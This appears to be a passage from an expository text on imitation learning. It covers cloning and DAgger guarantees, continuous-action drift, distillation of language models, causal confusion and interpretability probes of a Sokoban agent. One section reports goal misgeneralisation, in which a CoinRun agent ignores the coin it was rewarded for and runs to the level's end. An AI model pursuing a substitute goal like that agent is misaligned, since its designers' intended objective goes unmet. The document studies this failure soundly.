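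The older quadratic example by Ross and Bagnell is weaker evidence against cloning because it takes the clone's error rate as given and shows how badly a clone with that error rate can perform. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would solve that example perfectly after a single demonstration.

Knowing how the environment works can help where queries do not. A learner that knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state, for instance from an accurate simulator, can calculate which states a candidate policy would visit. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm MIMIC-MD copies the expert in every state that appears in one half of the demonstrations. In the remaining states, it looks for actions that make its visits match those in the other half. Its excess cost is at most about the smaller of |S|T^1.5/n and T√(|S|/n). In the example above, this reduces the figure from 10 to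 1. However, finding the best match can take a lot of computation.

### Counting errors per run

Many cloned policies output a probability for each action, and training minimises the *log loss*. The loss at each step is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gives the expert's action. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over a demonstration depends on the probability that the policy would have chosen all of the expert's actions in sequence, so minimising it fits the policy to whole demonstrations as well as single decisions.

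Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used this to derive a much better bound for cloning. They assumed that the expert is deterministic and that the policy class Π contains the expert's policy. If Π contains |Π| policies and each step costs between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8T log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

log|Π| measures how much the learner has to find out. If T = 100, log|Π| = 20 and n = 1,000, the new bound is T log|Π|/n = 2, ignoring constants. In the older analysis, supervised learning guarantees an error rate ε of about log|Π|/n = 0.02, so the bound T²ε is 200, which is vacuous because the task's total loss is at most 100. With its constants included and δ = 5%, the new bound is about 19, which is still informative.

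The new argument bounds the chance that a run contains any error, so unlike the proof of the T²ε bound, it does not have to multiply a per-step error rate by the number of steps.

If all the policies in Π are deterministic, we can see why that chance is small by counting them. With log|Π| = 20, there are about 485 million policies. If a policy would disagree with the expert somewhere in 3% of the expert's runs, its chance of matching all 1,000 demonstrations is 0.97^1,000, or about 6 in 100 trillion. Even if all 485 million policies were this bad, the chance that any of them would match would be about 0.003%. A policy that fits every demonstration will therefore almost certainly get through at least 97% of runs without an error, however long they are.

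The proof for policies that output probabilities has three steps:

1. The clone can do worse than the expert only in runs where they disagree at some point, and then by at most T. The excess cost is therefore at most T times the probability of such a run.
2. This probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is driving. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so each is equally likely to reach one. There is no need to convert an error rate on the expert's states into one on the learner's.
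3. Log-loss training brings the clone's distribution over whole runs close to the expert's. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining difference by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions. It is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the probability of a disagreement is at most four times the distance.

### Why the two results do not conflict

The new bound can also depend on the horizon T through log|Π|. Suppose there are 50 states and three actions. A policy that uses the same rule at every step is defined by 50 choices of action, so log|Π| = 50 log 3, or about 55. If the policy may use a different rule at each of 100 steps, log|Π| is about 5,500. Allowing a separate rule at each of T steps multiplies log|Π| by T, so T log|Π|/n grows with T², as in the 2020 result.

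Most learners today use one network for all steps, which Foster and colleagues call *parameter sharing*. The weights that steer a kart through the bend at step 200 also steer it through the bend at step 700, so a demonstration of one bend helps with the other. Forward training doesn't share parameters because it uses a separate policy for every step.

They also derived a bound for a version of DAgger that uses log loss. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic terms, it is u/n times the sum of log|Π_t| over all steps, where Π_t is the set of rules available at step t. The following figures assume that T = 100, u = 4, n = 10,000 and log|Π_t| = 20:

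| | Bound for cloning | Bound for DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One rule shared by all steps | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A separate rule for each step | 20 | 0.8 |

Queries greatly improve the guarantee in the second row but don't improve it in the first. These are upper limits, so the first row does not mean that DAgger would perform worse. But Foster and colleagues proved that for some policy classes with shared parameters, no interactive method can improve on cloning. In their example, a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every learner's excess cost is at least on the order of T/n, even if u is 1 and the learner can query the expert.

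Their experimental results are mostly consistent with this. They cloned experts for Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and the Atari game BeamRider, and scaled the rewards so that longer tasks did not automatically have larger losses. The clones' shortfall did not increase with the horizon in either task, but it did in a third, where a network had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Longer strings need a more complex expert in that task, so log|Π| also grows.

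The bound also holds only if the expert is deterministic. If the expert chooses partly at random, the excess cost can be on the order of T√(log|Π|/n), which is about 14 instead of 2 in the first example. Interaction does not improve this worst case either.

Foster and colleagues still find cases where queries help. In one example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. A clone has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction. In another, a learner can identify the expert's policy at once by deliberately going to a state that the expert never visits, but cloning and ordinary DAgger never find that state. Foster and colleagues admit that these examples are somewhat contrived.

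### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements does not work for continuous actions such as steering. If the expert steers at 0.3 and the learner at 0.3001, this counts as a disagreement, so practically every run contains an error from the first step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can get within about 1/n of a smooth expert on average and still have an expected 0–1 loss of 1. Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can grow during the run.

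In the worst case, such errors grow exponentially with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks where this happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is *stable*, which means that the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor per step, both with the expert in control and with no control. Their result covers learners that are also smooth, look only at the current state and add either no random noise or noise of a fixed kind. Over T steps, such a learner's worst-case excess cost is at least of the order of 1.05^T times the error that supervised learning can reach on the expert's states, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,300 for 200.

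A simplified example shows how a control can make a stable system unstable. Let x be a vehicle's deviation from its course, which shrinks by a tenth per step if nobody acts. A control u also shifts the vehicle, but the learner does not know in which direction, so the next deviation could be 0.9x + u or 0.9x − u. In the first system, an expert might choose u = −0.5x, which reduces the deviation to 0.4x. In the second system, the same rule increases it to 1.4x, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.84 within 20 steps.

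If the expert never leaves the course, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Here it could do nothing and let x shrink. The actual construction, which has more dimensions, rules this out because a policy that does nothing would match the expert's recorded actions poorly.

The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's runs, including inverse and offline reinforcement learning, as long as it produces a policy of this simple kind. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Exponential growth is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues found no growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

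Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on one of their difficult systems. Ordinary cloning with squared loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing random noise in stages, did better, especially when it carried out four or eight actions before observing the system again. Sending no control signal caused larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than any learned policy.

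### Longer chunks and disturbed demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that carrying out actions in *chunks* of several at a time can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without control. Within a chunk, the policy does not react to the consequences of its own errors, and the system has time to reduce them.

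In the simplified example, suppose the policy plans its actions for the first system but is in the second. Each chunk of ℓ actions then multiplies the deviation by 2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.4^ℓ, which is 1.4 for single actions, 1.17 for chunks of five, 0.95 for seven and 0.70 for ten. With chunks of seven or more actions, the deviation shrinks even though the policy is wrong about the direction of its controls.

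Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunks are long enough and the policy is stable in the system it plans for, the squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants.

They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, using policies trained on 100 runs of a deterministic expert. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting more actions without carrying them out had little lasting effect. The policies could see the full state, so missing memory cannot explain the gain. In Zeng and colleagues' furniture task, chunks also helped, but only when demonstrations were few.

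Chunks suit this arm because the policy only outputs target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them and corrects small deviations. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that has no such controller.

For systems that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case if it learns only from the expert's ordinary runs. The data themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this once, before training:

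1. Record some of the demonstrations as usual.
2. In the others, add random noise to every action before the system carries it out, so that the expert has to correct the resulting deviations.
3. Record the action that the expert intended, without the noise.
4. Train a clone on both sets together.

This resembles Arentz's flight training with random disturbances. The noise helps because it enters through the same controls as the learner's future mistakes, so it pushes the system in the same directions those mistakes will. The directions in which errors grow fastest also get the most data. If the expert can keep the system stable and both expert and system are smooth, the squared deviation is at most on the order of T times the training error.

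On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at high noise levels. Using only disturbed runs also leaves the clone with too little data about the expert's normal route, because those runs drift away from it.

Cloning on the mixed data did about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger and DART, an older method that repeatedly adjusts the noise to match the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART could do worse than cloning, partly because poor early policies led to unhelpful data. In such tasks, a single round of disturbed demonstrations can replace repeated queries. But the disturbances must be safe, and Zhang and colleagues warn that random noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. They leave open how much additional queries would help.

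### A learner too small to represent the expert

All the favourable results for log-loss cloning assume realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A small network may be unable to reproduce a large expert's choices, however many demonstrations it gets. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that querying the expert can solve this problem if the learner learns which actions are equally good instead of trying to copy every choice.

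A town might have 1,000 crossroads where turning left and turning right are equally good but going straight on leads to a dead end. At each crossroads, the expert always turns the same way, but the choice between left and right is arbitrary. There are 2^1,000 possible combinations of these habits, so log|Π| is about 693. But all of these experts share the same Q-function, which assigns a high value to left and right and a low one to straight on.

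Viano and colleagues assume only that the learner's class of Q-functions, 𝒬, contains the expert's Q-function. The learner observes no rewards and can only query the expert for the action it would take, whereas AggreVaTe also needs to observe costs.

Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), starts from an equation that follows from swapping expert and learner one step at a time, as in the proof of the uTε bound:

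return of π* − return of π = Σ E[Q(s_t, π*(s_t)) − Q(s_t, π(s_t))].

Here Q is the expert's Q-function in terms of rewards, the sum runs over all steps, and the states come from the learner's own runs. The learner does not know Q, so it guards against the worst candidate in 𝒬. For each step of the task in turn, OVI does the following:

1. It runs the policy learned for the earlier steps many times and asks the expert for an action in each state reached.
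2. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions at this step.
3. It finds the Q-function in 𝒬 that gives the expert's actions the largest average advantage over the learner's.
4. It raises the probabilities of actions to which this Q-function assigns high values, then repeats steps 3 and 4.
5. It keeps the average of the policies from all these repetitions.

Suppose 𝒬 contains two functions for the town. One gives left and right a value of 1 and straight on a value of 0, and the other does the reverse. The learner begins with a probability of one third for each direction. Under the first function, the expert's choices have an average value of 1 and the learner's 2/3, so the expert leads by 1/3. Under the second, the expert is behind by 1/3. OVI therefore uses the first function and raises the probabilities of left and right equally, without needing to learn the expert's habit at any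 particular crossroads.

The guarantee depends on the size of 𝒬 and not on the policy class. To come within g of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ, OVI needs at most about

T⁵ Q_max⁴ log|A| log(|𝒬|/δ)/g⁴

queries, up to further logarithmic factors, where |A| is the number of actions and Q_max is the highest possible return. This is a very large number for long tasks, and halving g multiplies it by 16. A variant called OVI+ reduces the dependence to T³Q_max²/g² for expert queries, though not for the learner's own runs.

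Offline learners cannot have such a guarantee. Viano and colleagues constructed tasks with only two steps and two candidate Q-functions in which every offline method needs on the order of |S|/g demonstrations. With a million states and g = 0.1, that is around ten million. Even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough for a learner that chooses actions only by their estimated values. If two actions have the same value and the expert always takes the first, such a learner will sometimes take the second. It then arrives in a state that no demonstration contains, where querying the expert would have shown it what to do.

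Viano and colleagues ran four standard control tasks, including a version of pole balancing, with 10 demonstrations for each offline method, 10 rounds of labelled runs for each interactive method and 50 repetitions. The expert networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, while the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. At 64 neurons, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI led at every size and still did well with two neurons per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns values, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. For the smallest learners, then, neither querying the expert nor learning values was enough alone. However, the tasks were small, and the experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps.

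A policy trained with OVI is also a poor source of information about its expert. In another artificial task, its return approached the expert's, but the distribution of its runs stayed as far from the expert's as before. DAgger's runs became more like the expert's, but its return improved more slowly.

### Language models that learn from larger ones

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. In imitation learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and T is the length of the answer. *Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

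Training the student with log loss on text the teacher has written is behavioural cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text, the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point, and the student adjusts its own probabilities towards the teacher's. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) and Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), among others, have trained models this way. As with DAgger, the student gets labels for its own mistakes, such as writing a wrong line in the middle of a calculation, which the teacher would never have done.

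Querying the expert takes much less effort here than on the kart track, because a teacher model can process a finished text of 1,000 tokens in a single pass. However, this requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

The student's size is a better reason for on-policy distillation than the length of the text. Cloning loses its guarantee when the student cannot represent its teacher's policy, and Viano and colleagues consider it unlikely that a student can. Length by itself is not enough, because the student uses the same weights for every token, and in Foster and colleagues' analysis queries have no general advantage in that case.

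They also show how OVI would apply to mathematical or programming problems whose answers a program can check. An earlier method that learns a reward for complete answers must search among all possible answers. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. OVI replaces this search with 100 successive choices among 50,000 tokens, but it needs a teacher to query and a network that can represent the value of an unfinished answer. Viano and colleagues have not tested OVI on language models and leave open whether the gain carries over to them.

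### Stopping when conditions have changed

The policies discussed so far are meant for the conditions in which they were trained. A car trained on dry roads won't learn to steer in snow from more dry-road demonstrations or a better loss function. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) propose *selective imitation*, in which the policy stops when its training data no longer determine what to do. The expert can then take over, and so spends time only on the runs that need it.

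The learner gets ordinary demonstrations from the old conditions, but its recordings of the expert in the new conditions show only states, not actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where drivers went but not how they moved the wheel. The policy should rarely stop under the old conditions, and in the new ones it should do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, first finds all the policies that fit the demonstrations. It lets one of them drive and uses a few of the others as *validators*. The driving policy stops as soon as a validator would choose a different action. If two policies fit the dry-road data but disagree about a snowy bend, the data do not determine how to take it.

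Using every fitting policy as a validator would stop the car too often, so the algorithm uses the recordings from the new conditions to pick a small group. Any fitting policy could be the expert's, so whichever one it is, the group should stop the car no later than that policy's first disagreement. Goel and colleagues proved that a group of at most ⌈1/ρ⌉ validators, drawn at random from a suitable distribution, is late on at most a fraction ρ of the recordings on average. For ρ = 5%, 20 validators are enough, however long the task is.

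With n recordings of each kind, the rate of unnecessary stops and the excess cost (as a share of the maximum) are both at most on the order of √(log|Π|/n). The constants are large, so when log|Π| = 20, guaranteeing that both are at most 10%, with a 5% chance of failure, takes about three million recordings of each kind.

The experiments used a simplified version and only 30 demonstrations. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the clone and the expert disappeared when the expert took over at each stop:

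| Task | Share of the gap closed | Runs with a stop under the old conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker at 40% motor torque | 51% | 1.6% |

More of this benefit comes from stopping on disagreement than from choosing the validators carefully. The chosen group clearly beat a random group of the same size only on the pendulum. In the other tasks, the random group and a simple vote among many policies did about as well.

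The method helps less when the change leads to states that look familiar. With milder changes, the walker closed only 11–14% of the gap, and none of it after a single shove at the start. Under a large change, the policy may stop in nearly every run. The calculation also assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty, which isn't true of a busy human supervisor.

### Conditions and methods

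The conditions below can overlap. For example, a small student model that also faces changed conditions needs more than one of these methods.

| Condition | Method it favours |
|---|---|
| Discrete actions, a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, and one policy for all steps | Cloning with log loss |
| A separate policy for each step, and mistakes that are easy to repair | DAgger |
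| Few states, known dynamics and no expert to query | MIMIC-MD |
| Continuous actions in a system that is stable without control | Cloning with action chunks |
| Continuous actions in a system that only the expert keeps stable | Cloning on a mix of normal and disturbed demonstrations |
| A learner that can represent the expert's Q-function but not its policy | OVI |
| A small language model with cheap access to a larger one's probabilities | On-policy distillation |
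| Changed conditions, with an expert ready to take over | Selective imitation |

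## Finding out what a trained policy relies on

The methods described so far train a policy to agree with its expert or earn a high return, but neither result shows which features of the scene the policy responds to. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem around 1990 with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University.

### ALVINN and the ditch

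Pomerleau trained the first version of the network, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on simulated pictures of roads. He trained the next version, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, on examples of a person driving the van.

The camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, supplies 960 inputs. Each input connects to five hidden units, and each hidden unit connects to 30 outputs, for a total of 4,950 connections. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. The middle outputs stand for driving straight ahead and the outer ones for increasingly sharp turns. The van steers towards the centre of the peak of activity around the most active output.

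A person who drives down the middle of the road never shows how to return there. Pomerleau solved this problem by geometrically transforming each camera image into 14 more, which showed the road as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointing up to 6° off course. His software labelled each new image with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was aiming for. These labels serve much the same purpose as DAgger's expert queries, but they come from a formula rather than from the expert.

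Long straight stretches caused another problem, because a network trained only on straight road for a while loses its ability to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 training images. Each batch of 15 new images replaced old ones with similar steering directions, so a straight stretch could not replace the images of bends. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer by itself.

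The network steered accurately. In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau had the van drip water along a 140-metre test road and measured the trail. The network averaged 6.9 cm from the centre of the road, and its human trainer averaged 5.7 cm.

Pomerleau also trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it had trained in, but in the other direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that, because the road looked so much like its surroundings, the network had developed only weak detectors for the road itself and steered mainly by the position of the ditch. On the way back, the ditch was on the left, and the weak road detectors could keep the van on the road but not steady.

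The 14 extra images could not have prevented this, because the ditch is to the right of the road in all of them. Held-out images from the same drive would not have revealed the problem either.

### What each hidden unit contributes

Pomerleau had already answered Sammut's objection that neural networks are hard to interpret. A central claim of his thesis is that they "are not just black boxes". He agreed that understanding how a network works is important, because it can show where the network is likely to fail.

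He began by drawing the weights of each hidden unit as a picture. In networks trained on roads of a single width, the hidden units responded to whole roads at particular positions. If the width varied, they responded to the edges of the road instead. But many pictures were hard to interpret, and none of them showed how the hidden units worked together. Pomerleau therefore developed *sensitivity analysis*, which he and his supervisor also presented separately in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993). It has four steps:

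1. Show the network images of a road at many positions and angles, and record the activation h of one hidden unit for each image.
2. For each image, find the output that stands for the correct steering direction, and look up the weight w from the hidden unit to that output.
3. Multiply the two. The product h × w is the hidden unit's contribution to the correct answer.
4. Add up the contributions of all hidden units to find out whether the network turns on the correct output.

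Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 when the road is on the left, and a weight of 0.6 to the correct output, a left turn. It contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to that output. When the road is straight ahead, its activation might be −0.5 and its weight to the "straight on" output −0.4. The product is 0.2, so the unit supports the correct output again. Pomerleau found a unit that behaved this way, which would have been easy to miss in a picture of the weights.

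In a network with four hidden units, two supported the correct output at nearly every road position while the other two worked against it. Pomerleau found that the second pair was suppressing wrong answers when he repeated the analysis for an incorrect output, 15 places away from the correct one. The analysis of the correct output alone had made these units look harmful.

He also analysed a network trained without the shifted and rotated images, on a road with no left turns. Its weights looked normal, but the analysis showed that the network strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn.

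The method works best for tasks in which the important features vary smoothly, as the position and angle of a road do. It detects only the effects of features that someone decides to vary. An analysis of road position and angle would not have revealed that the network relied on the ditch unless the ditch had moved independently of the road. Pomerleau's claim is convincing for a network with five hidden units, but it is weak evidence about networks with billions of weights.

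### Causal confusion

Some misleading features come from the expert's own actions, which leave traces in the learner's observations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

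Such a rule can have a low error rate. Suppose the driver brakes five times in 1,000 steps, for 20 steps each time. A clone that copies the light is wrong only at the first step of each braking period and the first step after it, which is ten steps in total, or 1%. But when the clone drives, the light is off at the start, so the clone doesn't brake and the light never comes on. Cowling's robot arm stayed at rest for a similar reason.

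De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, now better known as *causal confusion*. The pedestrian in the road is a cause of the expert's action, while the light is a *nuisance variable*, which is correlated with the action but does not cause it. Extra information can therefore make a clone worse, because the clone can use it to predict the expert more easily.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games in which some policies were also shown the expert's previous action. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

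De Haan and colleagues also cite results by Wang and others for simulated driving, where one of two otherwise identical networks received the car's recent path as an extra input:

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the network that predicted worse did better on all three driving measures. Disturbances during the demonstrations, which usually help reduce drift, did not prevent the problem.

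### Finding the causes by intervention

Better statistics on the same demonstrations may not reveal which variables cause the expert's action. In MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable carries about that action. The two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the nuisance variable carried 0.65. A standard remedy is to measure what each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. By that measure, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, because the past almost completely determines the present state, so the test would rule out the real causes along with the nuisance variable.

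The alternative is to set a variable directly and see what the expert does. If someone switches the brake light on by hand, the driver does not brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that matches the expert's response to all such changes must rely on the same variables as the expert.

The method first trains a single network to act on any of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n variables. For each training example, the program picks a subset at random, sets the other variables to zero and gives the network a list of the variables it kept. After training, the program searches for the right subset either by querying the expert in the states where policies using different subsets disagree most, or by running the policies and comparing their returns.

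Suppose a car has only two variables, the pedestrian and the light. The policy that uses only the pedestrian earns a return of 100, the one that uses only the light 20, the one that uses both 30, and the one that uses neither 10. Policies that use the pedestrian average 65 and those that don't average 15, so using the pedestrian raises the average return by 50. Policies that use the light average 25 and those that don't average 55, so using the light lowers the average return by 30. The program therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. Pong, which the researchers described with 30 variables, has about a billion subsets of variables, but this calculation needs only one weight per variable and a constant.

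On MountainCar and Hopper, comparing returns identified the correct variables and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. On Pong and one other game, it made the clone perform as well as one trained without the previous action. Expert queries worked on the two control tasks but not on the Atari games, possibly because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of success.

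Comparing returns requires a reward, and both versions of the method assume that each variable stands for a separate feature. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar variables together, the return after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the method only on tasks to which they had added the nuisance variable.

### Whether DAgger cures it

DAgger can correct the brake-light mistake. When the clone fails to brake for a pedestrian, the driver labels that state "brake". The dataset then contains many states with a pedestrian and no light, so a policy that copies the light no longer fits the data. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, DAgger reached good returns despite the nuisance variable, but it needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

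DAgger works here because the learner's own mistakes separate the light from the pedestrian. But no mistake can move a ditch to the other side of the road. As long as the van keeps driving in the same direction, steering by the ditch will fit every label DAgger collects on the dirt road. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl and may work out the cup's position from the bowl. Expert labels will not correct this if the cup and bowl are never separated.

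Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis. Spencer and colleagues treat a car that copies its own previous braking as a case of feedback and drift. In the brake light example, the two accounts lead to largely the same remedy, which is collecting labels for the states the learner itself reaches. They differ on the ditch example, where the learner may stay in familiar states until someone turns the van around.

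If the nuisance variable is known in advance, less demanding remedies are available. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action, without requiring the learner to act during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find variables that the learner should ignore, with no expert queries or rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or DAgger, which is general but demanding, and nobody has shown that any of these remedies works on more than one form.

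### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Agents trained by reward can make a similar mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently.

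This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward function was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level. Similarly, in inverse reinforcement learning, different rewards can explain the same driver's behaviour.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it follows a fixed rule without a goal. If the return is low and the first explanation makes the behaviour more probable than the second does, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, this test correctly distinguished an agent that walked to the goal's old position from one that got stuck. The test is impractical for large environments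 because there are too many possible rewards.

"Go to the end" could mean running to the right or looking for the wall at the end of the level. To find out which the agent was doing, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent also contained a second network, the *critic*, which estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence did not noticeably change them. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

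### Four kinds of test

Anyone examining a policy can apply four kinds of test, starting with those that need the least access to its inner workings.

1. *Change the input.* Edit one feature of what the policy sees, such as the brake light, and compare its next action. This isolates a feature, but an edited image may look so unnatural that the policy reacts to the editing.
2. *Change the environment.* Move the coin or turn the van round, then let the policy run. This shows the consequences for the whole task, although several features may change at once.
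3. *Probe the internal activations.* Check whether some piece of information can be recovered from the numbers inside the network. This shows that the information is present.
4. *Alter the activations and watch the action.* This shows whether the network uses them.

The first two tests can identify the features that affect an action. They provide little evidence about whether the policy plans ahead, because a large collection of habits can look like planning. A decision tree extracted from the policy can help identify which features to test, but it has the same limitation.

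### Reading a plan in a Sokoban player

The most thorough example of the last two tests is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). It examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent learned from reward alone, over 250 million moves, and has no built-in simulator of the game for trying out moves. Nevertheless, earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this design solve more levels if they have to wait a few steps before moving, as if they used the time to think. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent was really planning, which they define as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating their consequences and letting the result guide its behaviour.

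The network has three layers, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updates these numbers three times per move. The researchers guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square, the direction from which the character will next step onto it and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

They then trained *linear probes* to predict these values. A probe has a set of 32 weights for each possible value. It multiplies the square's 32 numbers by each set, adds up the products, and predicts the value with the highest total. The researchers got the correct values by recording what the agent later did in 3,000 games. As a control, they trained other probes on the visible board, because a probe might be able to predict the likely moves from the board alone. Probes on the network's activations did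 far better, so the network must have already done much of the computation needed to predict the values.

Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed during the first few moves. In one level, the agent's initial route led a box through a corridor where the character could not have got behind it to push. A longer route that avoided the corridor then replaced it. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate.

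### Changing the plan

This evidence does not prove that the agent follows the routes, which could be a by-product of whatever determines its moves. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for a chosen value to the agent's activations for a square.

As a simplified example, suppose each square holds two numbers instead of 32. One square holds (0.5, 0.6), and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "never" and (0, 1) for "left". The totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so the probe predicts "left". Adding the weights for "never" changes the square to (1.5, 0.6), and the prediction becomes "never". The prediction changes by arithmetic alone, so we still have to test whether the agent now avoids the square.

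The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent took the short route. They marked the squares on that route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent went the long way and still solved the level. For comparison, they added random weights of about the same size. Each figure is an average over five sets of weights, with 200 levels of each type:

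| | Character takes the long route | Same with random weights | Box takes the long route | Same with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the small difference for boxes in the first layer is weak evidence. The third-layer results are much clearer. In the examples examined, the edit also changed the rest of the predicted route, which suggests that the agent had made a new plan rather than just avoiding a few squares.

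They also examined the agent at 50 points early in its training. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the probes began to find good routes. This supports the view that the routes are part of how the agent plans, though two abilities can improve together for other reasons.

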